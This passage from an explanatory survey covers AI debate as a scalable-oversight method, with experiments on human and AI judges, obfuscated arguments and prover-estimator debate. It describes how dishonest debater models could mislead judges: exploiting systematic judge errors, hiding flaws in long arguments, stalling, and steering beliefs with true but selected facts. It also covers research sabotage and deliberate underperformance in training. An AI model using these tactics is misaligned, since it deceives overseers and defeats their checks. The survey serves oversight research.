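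The other main cause would remain even if every check were accurate. In these cases the judge, more often the weaker one, chose to check a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, confirmed it, and then trusted that debater more. The statement would have been true whichever side was right, so the check had a likelihood ratio of 1, in the terms of Goldman's example, and should not have changed the judge's mind.

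The experiment is too small to show how common this is, and it had no human judges. It also did not measure how often a judge would pick the right answer without reading a debate, so the wording of the answers may explain part of the judge's high accuracy without checks. Still, the official could easily make the same mistake. If one model says that the third girder has a 40-millimetre crack, she can confirm it in the inspection report, but doing so doesn't help her decide if both models accept the figure and disagree about what it means. In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, the debaters narrow their dispute until they reach a claim that one asserts and the other denies, and the judge checks only that claim. A judge who picks her own facts to check may choose one that both debaters accept, which doesn't settle their dispute.

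## Non-experts judging AI debates about science

The official at the road authority lacks knowledge of engineering rather than access to a text. She may also start with a mistaken belief, for example that any cracked girder is about to fail. Michael and colleagues did not test the effect of such beliefs, because their judges began each debate with no strong opinion.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both difficulties together in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a paper from the AI conference NeurIPS.

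### Ten unfamiliar technologies

The researchers chose ten developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, exascale computers and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. For each one they wrote a true and a false general statement, and then ten pairs of narrower statements. One false general statement is that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly at the speed of sound. A narrower pair concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who believes the general falsehood will probably choose the false statement here too.

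The results come from 507 people recruited online and told not to look anything up. Each person first chose between the general statements, and this choice showed whether they held the false belief. If one group was too large, the researchers dropped some of its members at random so that about half of the judges began with a false belief. Each person then chose a narrower statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and chose again.

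Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two narrower statements. Each had three turns of up to 100 words and did not know what the judge believed. In the debate on supersonic flight, one cited Concorde, which it said began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist. In the consultancy version, one copy defended either the true or the false statement while the judge questioned it for three rounds.

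A judge can check very little in a debate about science. She has no source story to consult and no software that marks quotes as genuine, so she has to take facts such as the date of Concorde's first service on trust. She can only compare the two arguments with each other and with what she remembers. Debates about mathematics can use a stricter rule. Under the judge's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a solution counts as wrong if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it. Science debates can't use this rule for empirical facts, because a debater can't prove by reasoning alone that, for example, Concorde flew.

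The debaters also never had to narrow their dispute to a single claim, which Irving and colleagues' game requires. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) is about this looser kind of debate.

### 53 right answers out of 92

| Set-up | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
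| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 / 73 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 / 68 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 / 57 |

Debate raised accuracy on the same question by 16 points, a statistically significant gain. But the judges gave 53 right answers out of 92, less than eight points above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about 9% of the time.

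The gain looks large partly because the judges started so far below 50%. People with the false general belief chose the right narrower statement only 20% of the time, compared with 62% for people without it. Bad luck may also have lowered the starting score. The other two groups began at about 51%, and people who guess again after an unlucky start tend to do better. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one.

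People in the consultancy group switched answers about equally often whether they began wrong (16 of 39) or right (18 of 41). One would expect this if people tended to believe whatever the consultant argued. The consultancy group's confidence also rose more than that of either debate group.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate moves judges toward the truth than that it makes them accurate. People who began with the false general belief were still right only 44% of the time after the debate. The nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size.

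The third group answered a different question about the same technology after the debate. For example, someone who had read about American policy might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues still suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because this score almost equals the 57.6% on the original question. But the uncertainty range for the difference between the two scores runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so it would also include the difference expected if nothing had carried over.

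Judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. In the debate and group-discussion experiments, judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of rulings met this threshold. Confident judges were right far more often in the hidden-text debates.

Carro and colleagues do not report how often Claude Opus 4.5, the model used for the debaters, would have answered correctly if asked directly, so the judges can't be compared with someone who simply accepted its answers. Weaker models did answer the same questions before reading any debate. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were each right about 85% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. A person who accepted any of these models' answers would have done far better than the judges. If people can't assume that the model is trying to answer correctly, consultancy is the more relevant comparison, and debate has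 a modest advantage over it.

The questions have weaknesses. The researchers took the true statements from sources such as NASA, but no specialist checked the finished pairs. For example, they count as true the general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which a specialist might reject if they took it to mean whole, working organs. Every judge also knew that exactly one of the two narrower statements was true, whereas an official choosing between two recommendations can't assume that exactly one is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a format closer to the official's situation, in which the judge rules on each debater's answer separately and may mark both wrong.

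### Judges who already hold strong views

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change because many people hold strong views on these topics. Judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs consulted either two AI advisors arguing for opposite sides or a single advisor.

Judges were 4% to 10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Judges with mainstream beliefs benefited most, improving by up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims, while sceptics who had first misjudged claims improved by 4.7%.

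In the study of unfamiliar technologies, the people with false beliefs gained 24 points, compared with 9 for the other group. This may be compatible with what Rahman and colleagues found, since a false belief about a barely familiar technology is probably easier to give up than one a person has defended for years. The people with false beliefs also had more room to improve, and neither group's change was statistically significant on its own. If the pattern Rahman and colleagues found is general, a debate can make both groups more accurate and still leave them further apart. An authority whose officials disagree strongly about a bridge shouldn't expect a debate to bring them together.

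### Three judges instead of one

A single judge who is right 57.6% of the time is not much use, but several such judges may be more accurate together. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. With a simple majority, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, so that one sure judge could outvote two hesitant ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant. After the debate, 47 groups were correct with weighted votes and 45 with a simple majority.

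The improvement over a single judge is roughly what arithmetic predicts. If each judge is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three judges vote independently and each is right 57.6% of the time, the majority is right 61.3% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. People who began with a false belief were right 44.4% of the time, and a majority of three such judges would be right only 41.6% of the time. In the experiment, groups in which most members began with a false belief reached 44.4% accuracy with weighted voting, while the other groups reached 86.1%. An authority would gain nothing by adding two more officials with the same misconception.

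Discussing the debates did not make participants more accurate. Other participants read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. They all lacked the relevant knowledge and talked only briefly, so they had less chance to learn from one another than the Arizona jurors had. When individuals instead discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each side, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

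### AI models as judges

The authority could save the official's time by having a cheaper model judge the debate. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from eight models. The table shows how six of those models judged when they had no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
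| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and the drop for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by about as much as debate did. Most of these models already had the relevant facts, so a debate could give them little new information but could still lead them to wrong answers.

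A judge's ability relative to the debaters may also matter. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate improved on consultancy only when the weak judge was above a certain capability level. Yet the human judges gained from debate, and they presumably knew less about the subjects than most of the models did. Kenton and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that judging a debate is unfamiliar to a model trained to answer questions directly.

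To imitate people with prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold the true or the false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one, moving it further towards whichever belief it had been given, though neither change was significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy improved with both beliefs, from 50% to 60% overall. These results may be weak evidence about real beliefs, because the models were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so they may have been playing a role.

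Rahman and colleagues had more success with human-like personas. Their AI judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona. The two studies induced beliefs in broadly similar ways but with different results, so an authority could not assume that giving its AI judges personas would help.

Some AI judges also discussed the debate in panels. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

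| Panel | Correct minority gave up the right answer | Mistaken minority adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges, different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges, different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The first two rows could mean that false positions are more persuasive, which would contradict the claim behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that took the judges' confidence into account. The copies with the false belief may also have followed their instructions more rigidly. The finding applies only to AI judges, since discussion among the human judges changed few minds in either direction.

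Forcing the copies to agree reduced accuracy more. In panels where most members held the true belief, accuracy fell from 93% to 82% when the panel had to reach a consensus. An authority that uses several AI judges would do better to count their votes than to require them to agree.

### Mistakes that a debater can predict

The debaters in these experiments were not looking for weaknesses in the judge. A model trying to win a false case would have an incentive to look for them, a practice researchers call judge hacking. Carro and colleagues summarise an argument by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win.

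The structured debate about the bridge shows why systematic errors are worse than random ones. The official checks only one of the 6,561 claims at the bottom of the argument. Suppose she misjudges 5% of those claims. If her mistakes are random, a dishonest model cannot predict them and wins about 5% of the time. But if she always misjudges the same 328 claims, perhaps because she misreads one type of sensor chart, a dishonest model that can identify those claims could base its argument on one of them. At each level it offers two true claims and one false one, so the honest opponent has to follow the false claim down to the chart that the official misreads. The dishonest model can then win nearly every time, even though she judges 95% of the bottom claims correctly.

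Carro and colleagues cite early evidence that models learn such tactics. When Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters against a weaker AI judge, accuracy on mathematical problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

As a remedy, Voudouris and his co-authors propose a jury whose members make different mistakes. If only one of three judges misreads the sensor chart, the other two outvote her, but if all three misread it, adding judges with the same weakness won't help.

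The results from the AI panels give some support for this. In panels of one model, majority votes were right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, which was not a reliable improvement. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered it in panels of one model. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not be the cause of this difference. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, or any panel against a debater searching for mistakes the judges share, which is the case the argument is about.

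### Steering a judge with true statements

A judge can also rule correctly and still be misled about something else. Suppose one model argues, rightly, for the weight limit on the bridge. Several true arguments would win the debate, and the model chooses one that dwells on four late repairs by a particular contractor. The official imposes the limit, but also remembers the late repairs when the contractor bids for the next job. The opponent had no reason to object, because the repairs were late and the dispute was about the limit.

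Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, model this worry mathematically. Their debater has the task of winning the debate and a hidden aim that the judge is not assessing. It pursues the hidden aim as far as it can while keeping its chance of winning above a set level. Since many arguments can win, the debater can choose which facts to present and how to frame and order them.

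In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, one model works through a long calculation and, at each step, states the probability of the next result. Its opponent can challenge any estimate. The judge then checks the challenged estimate by sampling and rejects it only if the error exceeds a fixed tolerance. The first model can therefore bias every estimate slightly without losing.

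Suppose the true probability is always 50% and the model shades it to 52%. This is like a coin that lands heads 52% of the time. The coin looks fair after ten tosses, but after 2,500 it will have produced about 50 more heads than a fair coin would, which seldom happens by luck alone. Holland and colleagues show that the information a debater can convey this way grows in proportion to the number of rounds, until there is nothing left to reveal. It also grows with the square of the shading, so doubling the shading conveys about four times as much per round. Small shadings do not affect who wins.

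This result measures what the record of a debate reveals about a hidden matter, whether or not the judge notices, rather than how far a person's beliefs would move. It therefore supports the worry about the contractor only indirectly. The test with related questions gives more direct evidence about people, but its results were too uncertain to establish whether a debate affects other beliefs.

Holland and colleagues partly address this by having the opponent also check several rounds at a time for small errors that persist. This leaves a debater less room for slight distortions but gives the judge more work. The guarantee covers only this way of conveying information. It also requires numerical estimates to compare, so it does not cover the choice to mention four late repairs.

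In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to debate because it rewards models for persuading the judge. They propose that AI agents work together to resolve their disagreements instead. But the agents may agree on the same mistake, as experts writing a joint statement before trial may, and the judge would then not know there was anything to dispute.

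## Long arguments split into steps, with one hidden flaw

An opponent protects the official only if it can find the false claim. The eight-level debate about the bridge relied on *decomposition*, splitting a claim into smaller claims that a person can check one at a time. If every step is small enough to check, the official can accept a conclusion too large for her to grasp as a whole. The difficulty arises when the opponent can tell that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false.

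### Summaries of summaries

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed *iterated amplification* in 2018 as a way to train AI on tasks too large for a person to judge. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones and gives those to several copies of a model. She combines their answers to answer the original question, and the model learns to give that answer directly. In the next round its copies can handle harder parts, so she can take on a larger question. The first experiments used small algorithmic puzzles, and a program took the person's place. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to this method. The main difference is that amplification answers every part of the question, while a debate follows only one.

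In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied decomposition to whole books. A model based on GPT-3 summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. The people training it could check a section's summary against a few pages of text instead of reading the whole book. People who had read the books judged that about 5% of the final summaries matched the quality of summaries written by people.

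Most of the summaries were therefore worse than a person's, even though people could check the work at every level. Splitting the book into parts may itself explain some of the gap. A clue in the second chapter may matter only because of how the book ends, and someone checking only that chapter's summary has no reason to object if the clue is missing.

### One false step in a hundred

Suppose the strongest model supports its bridge recommendation with a 100-step argument in which every step must be right. The official can judge any single step correctly but has time for only five. If one step is false and she picks her five at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. How much an opponent can help her depends on how much it knows about where the flaw is.

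| What the opponent can tell her | Steps she checks | Chance she finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Which step is false | 1 | 100% |
| Which block of ten steps contains the flaw | 5 | 50% |
| Only that the conclusion is wrong | 5 | 5% |

In the last case, if she began 50% confident that the argument was sound, five successful checks should raise her confidence only to about 51%.

Random checks work better on an argument that fails only if many steps are false. If 20 of the 100 steps had to be false before the conclusion failed, five random checks would expose a false step 68% of the time.

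A sound argument of the first kind is also hard to defend. If the official is 99% sure of each of the 100 steps, and errors in the steps are independent, she should be only 37% sure of the conclusion. A dishonest opponent can point this out without identifying a mistake.

### A number with factors that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a flaw that nobody involved, including the opponent, can feasibly find. They illustrate it with the factors of a large number, but starting with a small number shows how the debate should go.

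Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. A number that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 93 here, so Alice splits her claim into two smaller ones, that no number from 2 to 46 divides 8,633 and that no number from 47 to 92 does. Bob knows that 89 is a factor, so he disputes the second claim. Alice has to split that range again, and after a few more rounds she is defending the claim that 89 does not divide 8,633, which the official can refute with one division.

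Alice can make the same argument about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number of the kind used in encryption. One of her two ranges must contain a factor, but to pick the right range every time, Bob would have to factor the number, which is far beyond any practical computation. If he guesses, each split halves the chance that he is still following the false claim. After ten splits that chance is less than one in a thousand, and about a thousand splits remain.

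Bob can still be sure that Alice is wrong, because a test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If 8,633 were prime, dividing 2 to the power of 8,632 by 8,633 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 is not prime, but this result does not reveal that its factors are 89 and 97. Computers can do this calculation quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits, and practical tests such as Miller-Rabin refine the idea.

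Bob cannot win just by showing the official the result of the test, because she has no reason to trust the test until he proves that it works. His proof is also an argument with several steps. Alice can reply that one of his steps must be wrong, although she cannot say which, just as Bob says about her ranges. Every step the official checks in Bob's proof will be correct, and so will almost every step she checks in Alice's argument.

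Bob would probably win the prime number case anyway. The proof that the test works is short enough to check in full, and the official may accept that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to make debate fail. They worry about subjects in which the expert's reason for disbelief has no short proof. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that an argument takes a wrong approach, but a layperson can't check that sense, and a dishonest physicist can claim to have it too.

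### How to build such an argument

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that does not depend on prime numbers. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She chooses an unrelated statement A that has an even chance of being true, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together the two claims imply F. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. Exactly one claim is false, and anyone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

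Alice can defend each claim in the same way, with another uncertain statement. Two rounds produce four claims, one of them false, and ten rounds produce 1,024. In an argument in ordinary language, she would choose statements that sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano suggest using a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, she has either reached something true or collected several false assumptions that make her answer easy to defend.

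### Debates about physics

The problem emerged from debates between people. A team at OpenAI started this work in the second half of 2019 to find out how people could get correct answers from experts in unfamiliar subjects (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). The questions were physics puzzles that confuse most people but have clear answers, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the puzzles were hard for them.

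Dishonest debaters at first won by being evasive or by changing what they meant by an earlier statement. The team responded by requiring debaters to state separate claims, and each round continued with an objection to one of them. The team also let debaters question an opponent's teammate who had seen the debate only up to a disputed statement. If the teammate's explanation differed from what the opponent said later, the judge could see the inconsistency. With AI debaters, a saved copy of the model could take the teammate's place.

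These rules did not stop obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied, and it would look like an honest argument. Honest arguments were also long, and two examples already contained about 30 claims each when less than half written out. The largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom was whether it was 96% or almost 100% likely to be true. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is probably too much to ask of a layperson.

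Barnes and Christiano published examples but no error rates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their debates show that people can produce arguments with hidden flaws, but not how often a judge would accept one. A model trained to win debates might produce them more readily than people do.

The problem also affects iterated amplification. If somebody splits a question into parts that the model cannot answer, the result can look just like that of a good split unless a person unpacks every part. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if a random search would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believe many important decisions have no argument like that.

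### Running out the clock

A dishonest debater can also win by wasting the judge's time. In the physics debates, one tactic was to keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached a claim the judge could assess. To counter this, the team deducted a small part of a debater's score each time that debater chose where the debate went next.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a mathematical model in which the debaters reveal true facts to a judge who will hear only a fixed number of them. The dishonest debater's best fact may be one that looks decisive but has an innocent explanation, such as that the crack in the third girder measures five millimetres more than last year. The honest debater might then need three turns to explain that the inspectors changed instruments, how the two instruments differ, and why the difference accounts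 for the five millimetres. If the judge stops listening after two, the judge is still misled.

Some questions put the honest debater at a disadvantage. If a claim is true only when all of 100 facts hold, the honest debater has to show all 100, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer wins in their model if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts. With one turn fewer, the result can be as wrong as possible.

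They also suggest detecting an unreliable debate by measuring how much the result depends on who speaks last. The road authority could run the debate twice, reversing the order of speakers the second time. If the official's ruling changed, she would have good reason to distrust both results. But a ruling that stays the same could still be wrong, because an obfuscated argument doesn't depend on the order of speakers.

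### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the first model writes out the complete argument before anyone looks for a flaw. Each step is simple enough for a person to judge, so the second model can go through all of them and find any false claim. The bridge argument has 6,561 claims at the bottom level, which a machine can manage, and the official still has to rule on only one of them.

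The method fails when the complete argument is too long to write. With thirty levels instead of eight, the bridge argument would have more than 200 trillion claims at the bottom. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the complete argument can be too long even when the model's own reasoning is short. The model may reach its answer through a learned shortcut that no person understands, so an argument that a person could judge cannot use that shortcut.

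The length of the argument matters much less to the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits, or single zeros and ones, a judge has to read to settle a debate. In their main method, one debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads which step it is, then its result and its two inputs. If the calculation has *s* steps, the number of bits is at most about

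log₂(*s*) + 3.

A calculation with 100 steps needs about ten bits, one with a million steps about 23, and one with a billion billion steps about 63. They conclude that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits needed grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

This result, which is the one in the first row of the table above, is encouraging for an official with little time. But the proof, like the one for PSPACE, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open how much a judge would have to read if the debaters had realistic limits.

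### Prover-estimator debate

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, proposed a different approach in 2025. In *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw and only has to estimate how likely each claim is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a revised version with these steps:

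1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer. Bob, the estimator, states how likely he thinks it is to be true.
2. Alice splits her answer into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. She splits that claim in turn, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

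At each level, the rules compare Bob's probability for a claim with the probability that his estimates for its parts imply. Alice gains an amount proportional to the difference if she correctly predicted its direction, and loses that amount if she didn't. At the last level, the comparison is with the person's ruling. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise from level to level, so if Bob's lies make an honest Alice lose points early, she can win back more when his estimates become inconsistent or are checked against the person's ruling.

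Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with the 100-step argument, and neither debater can find the false step. She splits the argument into ten blocks of ten steps. Bob knows that exactly one block is faulty but not which, so he rates the conclusion as false and gives each block a 90% chance of being right. Alice picks a block and says that 90% is too low. She splits the block into its ten steps, and Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being right. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low, and the official checks that step.

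Alice gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true, and loses 0.99 in the one case where it is false. On average, her obfuscated argument gains her nothing, even though Bob didn't know where the flaw was.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Whatever Alice's strategy, Bob has a reply that keeps her from gaining on average from wrong answers, and it doesn't need vastly more computing power than her strategy does. However, their bound on Bob's computing power grows roughly eightfold with each additional claim in a split, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few claims at a time.

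The guarantee applies to rewards averaged over many questions. It does not ensure that the judge can identify the right answer to each one. It is meant for training, where a model that gets more reward for telling the truth should learn to tell it. A single debate about the bridge would not give the official anything like a certificate, so she would have to trust that the training worked.

### Arguments that survive small errors

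The example also shows that the method can reward a true conclusion barely more than a false one. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but Bob mistakenly gives the same estimates as before. Alice now gains 0.01 every time, compared with an average of zero when the conclusion was false. To reward truth clearly, the method needs arguments in which small doubts about the steps cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

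Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number ρ (the Greek letter rho). Suppose that each claim supporting a true conclusion has a chance of at most ε of being changed to the wrong answer. The argument is ρ-stable if, however these errors are combined,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

A lower ρ means a more stable argument. If there is always exactly one wrong step in the 100-step argument, each step can have only a 1% chance of error while the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. By contrast, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, overturning the claim that most do means discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is about 4.

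Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found that ρ also sets a minimum on Bob's chance of finding a false claim by picking at random. If Alice's conclusion is false and Bob weights his choices correctly, that chance is at least 1 in ρ.

| What Alice says supports her conclusion | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false claim if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps that must all be right | 100 | at least 1% |
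| 50 of 99 studies, where a majority is enough | 50 | at least 2% |
| 66 of 99 studies, where a majority is enough | about 4 | at least 25% |
| 3 of 3 tests, where any two are enough | 1.5 | at least 67% |

This leads to simpler rules than in prover-estimator debate. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or pick a part at random for the next round. The guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

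Exposing a false conclusion can still take many debates. With *d* levels, a single debate exposes one with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. If every claim depends on a majority of 99 others, and ρ is 4 at each of four levels, this minimum is 1 in 256. About 770 debates, each ending with one human ruling, would expose a false conclusion with 95% probability. That is too many debates for one bridge file, but far fewer than the 96 million claims at the bottom of the argument.

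Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do substantially better if only a human judgement can establish whether a bottom claim is true. For the 100-step argument, five such judgements can improve the chance of telling a true conclusion from a false one by at most five percentage points, even if the opponent is honest and can see the whole argument. The official's 5% is therefore a limit unless the opponent knows something about the steps that helps it find the flaw.

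### Do real arguments meet the condition?

Nobody has measured how many real arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law. They accept that one false step can ruin a mathematical proof, and suggest leaving proofs to software that checks every step. The physics debates give some reason to doubt that arguments in other subjects are stable, since the honest arguments in those debates were also long and could fail because of a single error.

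The bridge file probably contains both kinds. The claim that few overloaded lorries use the road could rest on dozens of separate traffic counts, so a few bad counts would not change it. The claim that the girder can bear 7.5 tonnes may rest on one chain of calculations, each feeding into the next. The model could make this claim more stable by adding a test with a loaded lorry and a year of sensor readings, as long as any two of the three sources would establish it.

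If Alice knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, prover-estimator debate rejects her argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, because the method cannot tell true conclusions from false ones when the argument is unstable. But it leads to more false rejections. For example, an authority that refused every unstable argument might close safe bridges because the argument for their safety depended on a long calculation.

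Experts also miss flawed steps. The first version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability incorrectly in its main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and they are now among the paper's authors.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the system answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

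The developers would train the system through debate and continue training it during use. To show that it is safe, they would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the system close to the best possible strategy in the debate game.
- A system that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in only a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps that share small while the system is in use.
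- A small share of bad answers cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The second claim relies on prover-estimator debate, and so on stable arguments, and it also needs the human judgements used in training to be reliable enough. The first claim fails if the model deliberately avoids good strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out and say that nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind.

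The fourth claim would be hardest to transfer to the road authority, because the sketch's guarantee covers only settings where a few errors do little damage. A company may be able to tolerate a few bad research papers, but one wrong approval could make a bridge collapse. Escalated cases often reach a person because an error would do serious damage.

The safety case also holds only if all four of its main claims are true. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%. Buhl and colleagues suggest adding separate arguments, such as tests of the system's behaviour or studies of its internal workings, so that a flaw in one argument need not defeat the whole case.

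## Training models to write critiques and solutions that a weaker checker can use

The safety case assumes that debate can train a model to be honest. Researchers began with simpler kinds of training. Some trained models to write critiques, which point out faults in an answer, and others to write solutions that a weaker checker could follow.

With a critique, the official reviewing the bridge recommendation can check whether a particular fault is real, for example whether the load calculation leaves out the crack in the third girder. This is usually easier than deciding whether the recommendation is right, but critics also report faults that don't exist.

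### What an invented fault costs

Suppose again that the authority's model is right in 900 of 1,000 recommendations. A critic reports a real fault in 80 of the 100 wrong ones and a nonexistent fault in 180 of the 900 right ones. The official approves every recommendation without a reported fault and rejects the others if she believes the critic.

| How she treats a reported fault | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Correct rulings |
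|---|---|---|---|
| Believes all of them | 80 | 180 | 80.0% |
| Judges 50% of them correctly | 40 | 90 | 85.0% |
| Judges 70% of them correctly | 56 | 54 | 90.2% |
| Judges 90% of them correctly | 72 | 18 | 95.4% |

She would be right 90% of the time if she always deferred, so this critic makes her more accurate only if she can tell real faults from invented ones at least 69% of the time. A study of critics therefore needs to measure how often they invent faults and whether readers notice.

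### Early critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Reviewers listed every fault they could find in a summary. Those who also saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more faults than those who did not.

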